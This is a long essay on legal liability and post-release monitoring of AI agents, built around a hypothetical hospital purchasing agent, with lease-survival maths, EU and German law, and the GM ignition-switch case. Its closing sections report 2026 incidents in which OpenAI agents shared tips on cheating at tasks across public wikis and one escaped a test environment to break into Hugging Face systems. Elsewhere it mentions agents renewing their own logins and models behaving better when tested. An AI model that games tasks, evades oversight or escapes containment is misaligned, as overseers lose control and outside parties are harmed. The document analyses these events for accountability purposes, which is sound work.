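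An agent may keep running after its login expires. It might read patients' records through a second account, or send emails that staff act on. The developer and the hospital need to put an end date on every credential, because the agent can do harm until the last one expires.

A budget limits how much an agent can do before someone adds more money or computing time. Suppose the hospital allows its agent $50,000 of orders. At $2,000 a week, the money runs out after 25 weeks. If the agent malfunctions and orders $25,000 a day, it runs out in two days. But an agent that orders only $50 of gloves a week could continue for about nineteen years, and any of those orders could injure a patient. Because a budget is slow to stop an agent that spends little, it works best alongside a lease.

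Renewal helps only if a person has to think about it. The hospital could require a named employee to confirm that somebody still reads the orders the agent places and that the agent's list of substitutes still matches the suppliers' catalogues. With a 30-day lease, one of these checks would probably have fallen between May 2029, when the supplier reused the glove's code, and the injury in June.

Leases may also matter in court, as evidence that a safer design was available. A developer that sold the hospital an agent with a permanent login would have to explain why it had not offered an expiring one. It could answer that hospitals wanted software they could leave alone, but that answer would be much stronger if the login had expired by default and the hospital had turned the expiry off.

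### How long an orphaned agent survives

Suppose that each lease lasts *L* days and that the employee responsible for the agent leaves at a random moment during one of them. On average, half the lease remains, or *L*/2. When it ends, somebody may renew it even though nobody is watching the agent. Call the probability of this mistake *q*. Each mistake gives the agent another *L* days, after which someone may make the same mistake again. The expected number of wrongful renewals is *q* + *q*² + *q*³ and so on, which adds up to *q*/(1 − *q*). The agent's average survival time is therefore:

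*L*/2 + *Lq*/(1 − *q*)

If people wrongly renew one lease in ten, an orphaned agent with a 30-day lease keeps running for about 18 days on average (15 days left on the current lease plus 3.3 days from wrongful renewals). With a 365-day lease, the average is about 223 days (182.5 plus 40.6).

| Chance of a wrongful renewal (*q*) | Average survival, 30-day lease | Average survival, 365-day lease |
|---|---|---|
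| 0 | 15 days | 183 days |
| 0.1 | 18 days | 223 days |
| 0.5 | 45 days | 548 days |
| 0.9 | 285 days | 3,468 days (about 9.5 years) |

The formula assumes that the employee is equally likely to leave on any day of the lease, and that the chance of a mistake is the same at every renewal, whatever happened at earlier ones. It also assumes that the agent can do nothing once the lease ends, and that nobody discovers the agent before then.

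The hospital's administrator left in January 2028, seventeen months before the injury. If the login had needed renewal every March, two wrongful renewals would have kept the agent running until June 2029. At *q* = 0.1, the chance of both is 1%. A 30-day lease would have required about seventeen wrongful renewals in a row, which is practically impossible at that error rate.

People who have to approve a renewal every month may stop reading what they approve, so shorter leases are not always better. In the table, the agent runs longer under a 30-day lease with careless renewals than under a yearly lease with careful ones, 285 days against 223. The monthly lease loses its advantage only when people wrongly approve more than about 87% of renewals. A hospital with many agents might do best with short leases for those that can hurt patients and longer ones for those that only write summaries.

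### Automatic renewal

If a script renews the login, *q* is 1 and the agent never stops. Engineers may understandably write such a script because an expired login can interrupt a service that people need. An agent with broad enough permissions might also renew its own login to keep the gloves in stock. The authority to renew should therefore be kept out of the agent's reach.

Requiring a person to approve each renewal does not fully solve this. A new administrator who doesn't know what an agent does may approve it for fear of breaking something. Even a formal process can allow renewals to continue for a long time. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must explain in detail why they need longer to clear their land, and other members vote on each request. Yet ICBL-CMC found that 26 of the 32 countries with current deadlines had been working towards clearance for 20 years or more. Some of these extensions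 may well be justified. The hospital could reduce the risk with a rule that an agent stops unless the person renewing it can name who reads its orders.

### Failures that happen together

The formula treats renewals as independent, but an organisation that renews one lease carelessly will probably renew the next one carelessly too. Suppose there are 10,000 orphaned agents, each at a different organisation. If every renewal has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrongly approved, about 1,000 agents survive the first expiry, 100 the second and ten the third. If instead a tenth of the organisations always approve renewals and the rest never do, about 1,000 agents survive the first expiry, and the same 1,000 survive every later one.

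The average error rate at the first renewal is the same in these two cases, so to tell them apart, a developer would have to check whether the same customers keep approving agents that nobody watches. A yearly limit that nobody can extend without a full review would stop some agents that customers renew out of habit, provided that someone other than the usual approver does the review.

Technical failures can also coincide. One administrator may be authorized to renew every agent in a hospital, and one faulty server may keep accepting all the agents' expired logins. As with the mine's timer and battery, a second safeguard helps much less when the same fault can disable both.

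### When the end date causes the harm

A self-destructing mine can kill someone when it explodes on schedule, and an agent's scheduled shutdown can also cause harm. If the purchasing agent's login lapses on a Friday night, a ward may run out of gloves by Sunday. An agent replacing an order might cancel the old one and lose its access before placing the new one. After an interruption like this, people are also more likely to automate the next renewal, which removes the protection entirely.

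The developer can reduce this danger by withdrawing permissions in stages. The hospital's agent could first lose permission to choose substitutes but keep ordering the usual items. A week later, it could need a person's approval for each order, and its login would expire after that. This removes the riskiest permission first and gives the hospital time to notice. The warnings need to go to a department as well as a named employee, because that person may have left.

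## Which party answers for an agent after release

A developer can withdraw an agent's permissions in stages only if it still has access to the agent. For most of the history of product law, manufacturers had no such access to products they had sold, and courts took this into account when judging them.

### From the day of sale to a continuing connection

A company that made ladders in 1950 could inspect each one until a shop bought it. After that, the company usually did not know who owned the ladder or whether the owner had painted over a crack. Judging the ladder by its condition on the day of sale was fair to the company and relatively easy for a court.

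The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that companies now know much more about their customers and can reach them more easily, so an older objection to requiring warnings after a sale may be out of date. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law had warned of "costly and potentially crushing burdens" if sellers had to warn buyers about every risk they discovered later. Smith uses the word "proximity" for the information, access and control that sellers have over their products, the people who use them and the ways they use them. He recounts that a 2007 Apple update disabled iPhones that customers had unlocked without authorisation, and that in 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles. Companies with this much control over products they have already sold can hardly argue that sending a warning is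 too difficult.

Smith thinks proximity could widen sellers' duties, possibly to include updating products after sale. Companies worried about liability might then watch and control their products even more closely, which would widen their duties again.

A continuing connection can also cause injuries. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) describes lenders that remotely disable cars a few days after a missed payment. Some parents could not take a child to the emergency room, and some cars shut off while idling in an intersection. Crootof finds that companies face little liability for this, partly because their contracts notify customers of the practice and limit what customers can claim. *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* explains her proposed remedies, which include new product liability rules and fiduciary duties, which would oblige companies to look after their customers' interests.

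Remote changes can save lives too. In 2018 a Tesla software update shortened the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet. A company's ability to change its product remotely is therefore a reason to expect it to act when people are in danger, and to act carefully.

### The European test of control

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive contains a legal test much like Smith's idea. Under Article 11(1)(c), manufacturers normally escape liability if they prove that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from any of the following, provided that it is within the manufacturer's control:

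- a connected digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system;
- software, including updates;
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Under Article 4(5) of the European Union's text, a manufacturer has control of a product when it supplies a component or modifies the product, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. But if it presents a television as including a video app, it remains liable for defects in the app, even if users must download it from another company's website.

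Control also affects whether a product counts as defective. Under Article 7(2)(e), a court considers the time when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than its release. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, says this loosens the older approach, which was tied strictly to the time of marketing.

Suppose the developer hosts the hospital's agent in Germany and could have sent an update that compared product codes with current descriptions. The developer could not escape liability by showing that the agent worked properly until the supplier reused a code in 2029. The patient would still have to prove that the agent was defective, though Article 10 eases that burden when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The hospital's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third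 party's acts. The developer could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

The directive can make a manufacturer pay when the lack of an update causes an injury, but it does not oblige anyone to supply updates. The duty to provide security updates is in a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, according to that act's *Recital 31*, as reproduced by Prighter.

The patient has the better argument that the rule on missing updates covers an outdated glove list, though no court has yet decided the point. Article 11(2)(c) refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", without limiting them to security. The developer might argue that the rule covers only security holes, which would exclude the glove list, since the directive's recital on the subject discusses little else. But the wording of an article carries more weight than a recital.

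### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, but it does not decide who compensates an injured person. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines a provider as a party that develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as a party that uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

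The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties will apply from late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026). Software that orders gloves probably does not count as high-risk, so the hospital and the developer might not have these duties.

Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems narrower duties than providers have. They must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system. The law firm Freshfields notes that deployers must also use the information the provider gives them when they are required to assess the effects on data protection.

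According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital adapted its purchasing agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

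The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but still has to help. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes suits agents poorly, because an agent may take on a high-risk task that nobody chose for it. For example, a hospital might ask a general assistant to deal with a staff shortage, and the assistant might start ranking job applicants. It would then be unclear who had changed the assistant's purpose.

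Responsibility can also be unclear when several systems work together. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a ward alarm system uses that estimate to set its thresholds. The first system's provider releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm was tested with the old estimates, so it may now miss some patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. The update might not count as a substantial modification of either system. The product liability directive handles this somewhat better because it requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with the one in question.

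### Four ways to run the hospital's agent

Who could have prevented the glove injury depends on how the hospital runs the agent, not on legal labels. In the third arrangement below, the hospital uses open weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, published by the developer for anyone to download.

| Arrangement | Who can see what the agent does | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
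|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts everything | Developer, through the logs; hospital sees its orders | Developer; hospital can change some settings | Developer or hospital |
| Hospital runs the agent on a hosted model | Hospital; model company sees requests and replies | Hospital changes the harness and memory; model company changes the model | Hospital; model company can cut off its model |
| Hospital runs open weights | Hospital | Hospital; developer can only publish a new version | Hospital |
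| A third party has modified the agent | Whoever runs it; the original developer may see nothing | The third party, if it still has access, or whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

In each arrangement, the suppliers can also stop the orders by rejecting the agent's login.

The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest when the developer hosts the whole system. It can then compare logs from many hospitals, so it might notice a pattern of wrong substitutions where each hospital would see only a single odd order. Privacy rules may restrict what the developer's staff can read, but it can still search for product codes that no longer match their descriptions.

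When the hospital builds its own agent on a hosted model, the model company may see a request to order item 4471 without knowing that 4471 is a glove. It can withdraw the model, but the hospital's harness might switch to another company's, much as Zhao and Zhao's agent moved from Codex to Claude. The hospital could face strict liability, because Article 4(10)(c) of the directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The model company could be liable for a defective component. The model company has a defence if the defect is due to the hospital's design of the agent, which would probably be the case if the hospital had programmed the agent to trust an old list.

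With open weights, the hospital has nearly all the practical power. The developer of the weights may also be outside the directive, which does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that charges for its model cannot use this exemption. If a company builds exempt software into an agent it sells, that company answers for the defects.

Suppose a consultancy retrains an open model to read German catalogues and sells the hospital an agent built on it. If the retraining is a substantial modification outside the original developer's control, the consultancy counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. This defence works well for someone who fits a new engine to a boat with a rotten hull, but it is harder to use for a neural network, because retraining can alter the network's behaviour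 on tasks that nobody meant to change.

The AI Act may leave a gap for smaller changes to general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, not everyone who modifies such a model counts as the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that these smaller changes comply.

### Product liability or negligence

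American courts are still deciding whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal trial court held that a chatbot was a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan would still rely mainly on negligence and raises several objections to product liability.

Product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes, so it does not apply if a thief steals a badly protected model and uses it to kill people. It also does not apply if a company uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent and the model encourages a delusional person to attack someone. Negligence law can cover both cases.

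Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability directs a jury's attention to the product's design. Developers do not design a model's weights directly, since they result from trial and error during training. And a well-designed agent can still injure someone because the developer's staff ignored reports about it, in which case it would be odd for a jury to look for a better design.

The last objection concerns people who never chose the product. After a bomber made a bomb from fertiliser, an American court rejected a claim against the manufacturer because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The hospital patient is in a similar position because they neither bought the agent nor had any expectations about it.

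This last objection has less force in Europe. The directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, and it judges defectiveness by the safety "the public at large is entitled to expect". It also covers software that companies make for their own use. It does not cover services as such, so a failure by human staff to monitor an agent may still fall outside it.

Negligence also has a weakness, because the patient must prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. This would help the patient, but like Abungu's broad rule on foreseeability, it could end up close to strict liability.

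### Treating the agent like an employee

Employers must usually pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. Some scholars would make developers and users answer for AI agents in the same way. In the hospital case, holding the hospital liable on this basis seems sensible, because it would probably have to pay if a human buyer had ordered latex gloves from an old list without reading the description.

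Ramakrishnan doubts that the approach would work as well against developers. An employer is not normally liable for an employee's acts that are unrelated to the job. So if a user tells an agent to buy supplies for a party and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, the victim may have no claim. A downloaded model is also no longer working for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares it to a young person who receives job training from a charity and later injures someone while working for another employer.

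Courts would also have to decide when a machine's output counts as negligent. They could compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but if nearly all doctors used the same diagnostic model, its error rate would match the profession's and its output would never count as negligent. The results could also be arbitrary. A false answer about a poisonous mushroom might count as negligent if the model invented it, but not if the model copied it from its developer's faulty database, even though the harm to the person who ate the mushroom would be the same.

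Ramakrishnan accepts that the employee approach has one advantage, because employers can be liable for an employee's fraud. Negligence law, by contrast, does not usually compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, so the victim of a fraudulent agent may get nothing even if the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by extending the developer's own duty of care.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

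*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) starts from the relationship between the agent and its user. When the user controls each step, Yao would apply ordinary product law. When the user and agent work together, Yao would have courts borrow from the rules on contractors and professional advice. When the agent goes beyond anything the user approved, Yao compares it to an employee acting outside the scope of the job, and would also apply strict product liability.

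In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to spend that much. A court could use a log of the conversation and the agent's actions to see where the agent went beyond his instructions.

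Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard defines the developer's duty of care by four features. Roughly, an agent should check its limits before acting (constraint verification), make clear what it does not know (epistemic transparency), confirm its plans as it works (runtime grounding), and keep records that investigators can use (forensic logging). These features are much easier to test than a general duty to be reasonable. In Davos, a request for confirmation before any large payment would have prevented the problem.

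The standard fits the hospital case less well. The agent was allowed to substitute gloves and did so from its approved list, so the log might contain no departure from its task. The agent also had nobody left to confirm anything with. A reasonable design for an agent that may outlast its user would also have to specify what happens when nobody answers. For example, it could withdraw the agent's permissions in stages, starting with substitution.

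### Does this reward developers for giving up control?

If responsibility depends on control, a developer might escape it by publishing its model's weights, closing its servers and leaving the hospitals to cope. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation already encourages developers to publish weights to some extent. After a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which open model the attacker used, whereas a hosted model can leave logs. A company can therefore face less liability for releasing a model openly, even though this is the riskier way to release it.

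The best answer is that the developer chose to give up control while it still had it. A court applying negligence law can decide whether a careful company would have released the model that way. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability lacks this check because the company's reasons no longer matter. But under the European directive, a developer remains liable for defects that already existed when it gave up control. If hospitals can reasonably expect an agent to be repairable, the lack of any way to repair it might itself be a defect.

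A company may also find it hard to give up control under the directive, since control includes the ability to supply updates. A company that has published a model can usually publish a corrected version. If that ability counts as control, it could last as long as the company does. A court might read the directive more narrowly and find control only where the company has a working channel to its users. Even on the broad reading, the recitals protect a developer that supplies a safety update the owner fails to install, so publishing a correction would be safer for the company than not publishing one.

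Customers can also benefit when a company gives up control of an agent. A hospital that runs its own agent does not depend on a company that might go bankrupt or switch the agent off over a billing dispute. If the law penalised every such transfer of control, hospitals would be more exposed to the remote interference that Crootof describes.

It would be better to require developers to pass on what the next operator needs. The help that original providers owe under Article 25 is a useful model, but the exemption is too generous, because a developer can avoid the duty by clearly stating how its system should not be used. For the purchasing agent, a proper handover would include a warning that suppliers reuse codes and a simple way to turn off substitution.

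A developer could also keep control of its agent but avoid looking at what the agent does. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits already discourages companies from investigating their own products. A developer that has stored more than two years of the hospital's orders should answer for the mistakes that an ordinary check would have found, even if it never checked.

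## Monitoring products and agents after release

Thorough testing before release catches many of an agent's mistakes, but even a perfect result does not rule out thousands of injuries once enough customers use the agent. The developer would therefore still need to check customers' logs for years after release.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer tests an agent for 10,000 agent-days (an agent-day is one agent running for one day) and sees no harmful incident. If *p* is the chance of an incident on any one agent-day, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^10,000. When *p* is 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced an incident. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

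If customers ran 100,000 of these agents for a year, or 36.5 million agent-days, the upper bound would be about 10,950 incidents. Doubling the incident-free testing would only halve the bound. To bring it down to ten incidents a year, the developer would need about 11 million agent-days without an incident, which would take a thousand test agents thirty years.

The calculation also assumes that customers use the agent as the testers did. Ten thousand agents running for one day and 27 agents running for a year produce about the same number of agent-days, but the one-day test cannot reveal a mistake that takes months of stored memory to develop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing before release also misses changes that users and deployers make later, such as training the model further or connecting it to new tools. Some models can detect when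 they are being tested and may behave better during the test. A list of research priorities from a conference in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for tests that still work on such models.

A careful tester could have given the hospital's purchasing agent a fake catalogue with reused product codes. But such tests cover only the changes a tester thinks of, and the supplier in the example reused its codes 28 months after the release.

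Real use produces evidence much faster. On the first day, 100,000 agents complete ten times as many agent-days as the whole test and, at the upper bound, cause about 30 incidents. A developer could learn the same thing with less harm to the public by starting with 1,000 agents, which would match the test's agent-days in ten days and cause about three incidents at the same rate.

This helps only if someone notices the incidents. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that recruits staff for a company over many years. If it is biased, the worst effects may become clear only when someone compares many companies that use such agents.

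### The German duty of product monitoring

German courts require manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale, as part of their ordinary duty of care. Monitoring can be passive, which means collecting and evaluating complaints, or active, which means looking for problems, for example by reading accident reports and new research. A 1981 case concerned a fungicide that had stopped controlling apple scab because the fungus had become resistant. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, said that manufacturers must follow scientific developments that affect their products.

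The court extended the duty in 1986, in a case about a Honda Gold Wing motorcycle. Its rider had died in 1978 after the motorcycle became unstable at high speed on a motorway. The suspected cause was another company's handlebar fairing, a cover that deflects the wind. The court held that Honda and its German distributor had to watch for dangers that arose when owners combined the motorcycle with other firms' accessories. The duty covered accessories that the motorcycle needed, those that Honda had provided for (by drilling mounting holes, for instance), and those that owners commonly fitted.

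This helps the patient considerably if the hospital is in Germany. The danger came from combining the agent with a supplier's catalogue, and a purchasing agent needs a catalogue at least as much as a motorcycle needs any accessory. Passive monitoring would have meant reading hospitals' complaints about wrong deliveries, while active monitoring could have meant checking every few weeks whether the codes on the agents' lists still matched the suppliers' descriptions.

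The duty also has no fixed end date. If the injury happened in 2038, after the European repose period had ended, the patient could still argue that the developer was careless not to look for mismatched codes in 2037, even if nobody had complained.

How much monitoring a court expects depends on the danger and on what the company can reasonably do. Even a developer that has only published a model's weights can read bug reports and research on the model.

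### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors had evidence of a deadly defect for about a decade before it recalled the affected cars. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small models, the ignition key turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the airbags switched off.

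| Date | What GM did or learned |
|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves the switch although it turns more easily than GM's specification allows |
| 2004–2005 | Staff, customers and journalists report stalling; managers reject a repair as too expensive, and GM advises dealers to have customers take heavy items off their key rings |
| 2006 | The same engineer approves a stronger switch but keeps the old part number |
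| 2007 | A Wisconsin police investigator links the key's position to airbags that failed to open in a fatal crash |
| Spring 2012 | Some staff know that the switch can disable the airbags, as GM later admitted to prosecutors |
| 2013 | An engineer working for a dead driver's family takes switches apart and finds the unrecorded change |
| February 2014 | GM begins the recall, which eventually covers about 2.6 million cars |

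GM at first counted 13 deaths. The fund it set up for victims later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, partly because it considered a wider range of crashes. American law gives a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect to the regulator, but GM took about twenty months to report this one after some of its staff understood it.

Each department had part of the explanation. The engineers who dealt with stalling classed it as a customer convenience issue, because a driver can still steer a stalled car. They did not realise that the key also controlled the airbags. The staff who investigated airbag failures did not trace them to the key for years. The unchanged part number misled them further, because the failures were concentrated in older cars, and a switch that was apparently the same in every car could not explain why. An inquiry commissioned by GM and led by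 the former prosecutor Anton Valukas also described meetings where everybody agreed on a plan that nobody then carried out.

An AI developer could easily repeat these mistakes. When a hospital returns the wrong gloves for a refund, customer service might process the return without anyone asking who might have worn them. If a developer replaces a model without recording the date, investigators will treat two different products as one, just as they would if a manufacturer changed a switch without changing its part number.

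An AI developer would also have far more data to search than GM had. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 90% of harmful incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless agent-days. With 100,000 agents and 30 incidents a day, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 27 real ones daily, so about one alarm in 38 would be real. At one incident per million agent-days, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real, and the staff who check them would soon stop paying attention. The developer could better identify real incidents by looking for patterns across alarms, such as the same mismatched code at five hospitals.

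### Which reporting duties apply in December 2026

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act resembles the German duty of active monitoring. It requires providers of high-risk systems to systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

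Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to a European Parliament summary. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so they arguably already apply. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so the two articles probably have nothing to apply to before December 2027.

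The EU did not delay its oversight of general-purpose models, ComplexDiscovery reports. Article 55 requires providers of the models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The specific deadlines come from the EU's voluntary code of practice, although press reports sometimes attribute a 15-day limit to Article 55 itself. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

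By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with a law that took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | In effect in December 2026? |
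|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Not in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it | 2 to 15 days | Yes |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
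| New York | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Most of these duties begin only after serious harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or the disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that this definition refers to harm that has already happened, although the act as a whole is about risks. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but it includes some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

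Under a rule like this, GM would not have had to report a Cobalt that stalled on an empty road. Such near misses are especially useful warnings because they come before anyone is hurt. Requiring companies to report all of them would overwhelm regulators with reports of trivial errors, so a better rule might cover only failures that could easily have killed someone or that keep happening.

The glove injury might fall outside all of these rules. A purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, and California's law covers much larger disasters. If the agent runs on one of the riskiest general-purpose models, the model's provider might have to report the injury under Article 55, but the hospital may be the only one that knows it happened.

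### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

The most closely studied failures of monitoring at an AI company so far happened at OpenAI in 2026. From May to early July, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, to exchange tips on cheating at tasks. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and that about half of their accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. The tasks were of the kind companies use to train and test models, so the activity was linked to training, and no customer had set these agents to work.

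The Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. When the group published its findings on 4 September, OpenAI said that day that it could not respond to a report it had been unable to read. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and said that its disclosure practices needed to expand, but that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI did not say when it had first learned of the incident.

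*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI took up to two months to notice the activity, and the public learned of it about two months after that. The wiki's moderator had started deleting the agents' pages in June. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks before the report, but the researchers suspect an earlier date.

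OpenAI noticed a more serious incident sooner. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026), or for more than a week, according to Reuters. OpenAI itself disclosed this breach the same month.

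The wiki activity did much less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could reasonably treat the break-in as more urgent. But in both cases the agents were coordinating to cheat on tasks. If OpenAI had noticed the wiki in May, it would have had a reason to look for similar behaviour before July.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that by 9 September outsiders had found at least 12 more affected websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They could find these sites because the agents had left traces on public pages. If an agent alters a hospital's private records, nobody outside the hospital and the companies that run the agent will find the change.

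On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more cases. Any employee may now flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve third parties generally take longer. The delay can be justified, for example to give a victim time to repair its systems, but the public may wait longest to hear about cases like the wiki, where the agents affected someone outside the company.

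The framework's deadlines also do not shorten the time before anyone flags a case. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six cases to October 2025, while OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months. If both are right, at least four months passed before OpenAI observed the earliest one.

The EU's rules did not settle what OpenAI had to report. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the wiki case does not fit cleanly into any of the code of practice's categories. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. Euractiv reports in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it. It adds that the act does not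 make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The AI Office has since sent formal questions to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape during testing. Companies could hardly claim to be surprised if it did, since an agent that breaks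 into someone's computers does the same damage whether or not it is on sale.

### Does monitoring invade users' privacy?

A developer that monitors its agents also collects information about the people who use them. A hospital agent's logs may include which patients have allergies, and a personal assistant's may include a user's debts, messages and medical appointments. Chan and colleagues note that a company running an agent may choose not to store what users type, out of respect for their privacy.

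This objection is strong against reading conversations but much weaker against checking actions. Comparing product codes with their descriptions, for instance, reveals nothing about a patient, and the check could run on the hospital's own computers and send the developer only the number of mismatches.

Some harms show up only in the conversation, for example when an agent encourages a user to stop taking medicine. An automatic monitor can look for these, so staff need to read only the logs it flags. At the error rate in the earlier example, they would still read the private records of about a thousand people a day who had done nothing unusual. That is hard to justify for a shopping assistant, but it may be acceptable for an agent that advises psychiatric patients if the patients know about it and the readers are clinicians.

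Delayed harms also make it harder to decide how long to keep logs. Deleting them after 30 days protects users' privacy, but it would also delete the record of how the hospital's mistake began, with a list the agent built in 2027. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversations early but keep a short record of each action for years, including when the agent took it, who permitted it and which version of the model the agent was using.

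The agents were working on training and test tasks, so OpenAI had no customers' secrets to protect. Privacy therefore does not explain its slowness over the wiki.

### Does looking harder increase liability?

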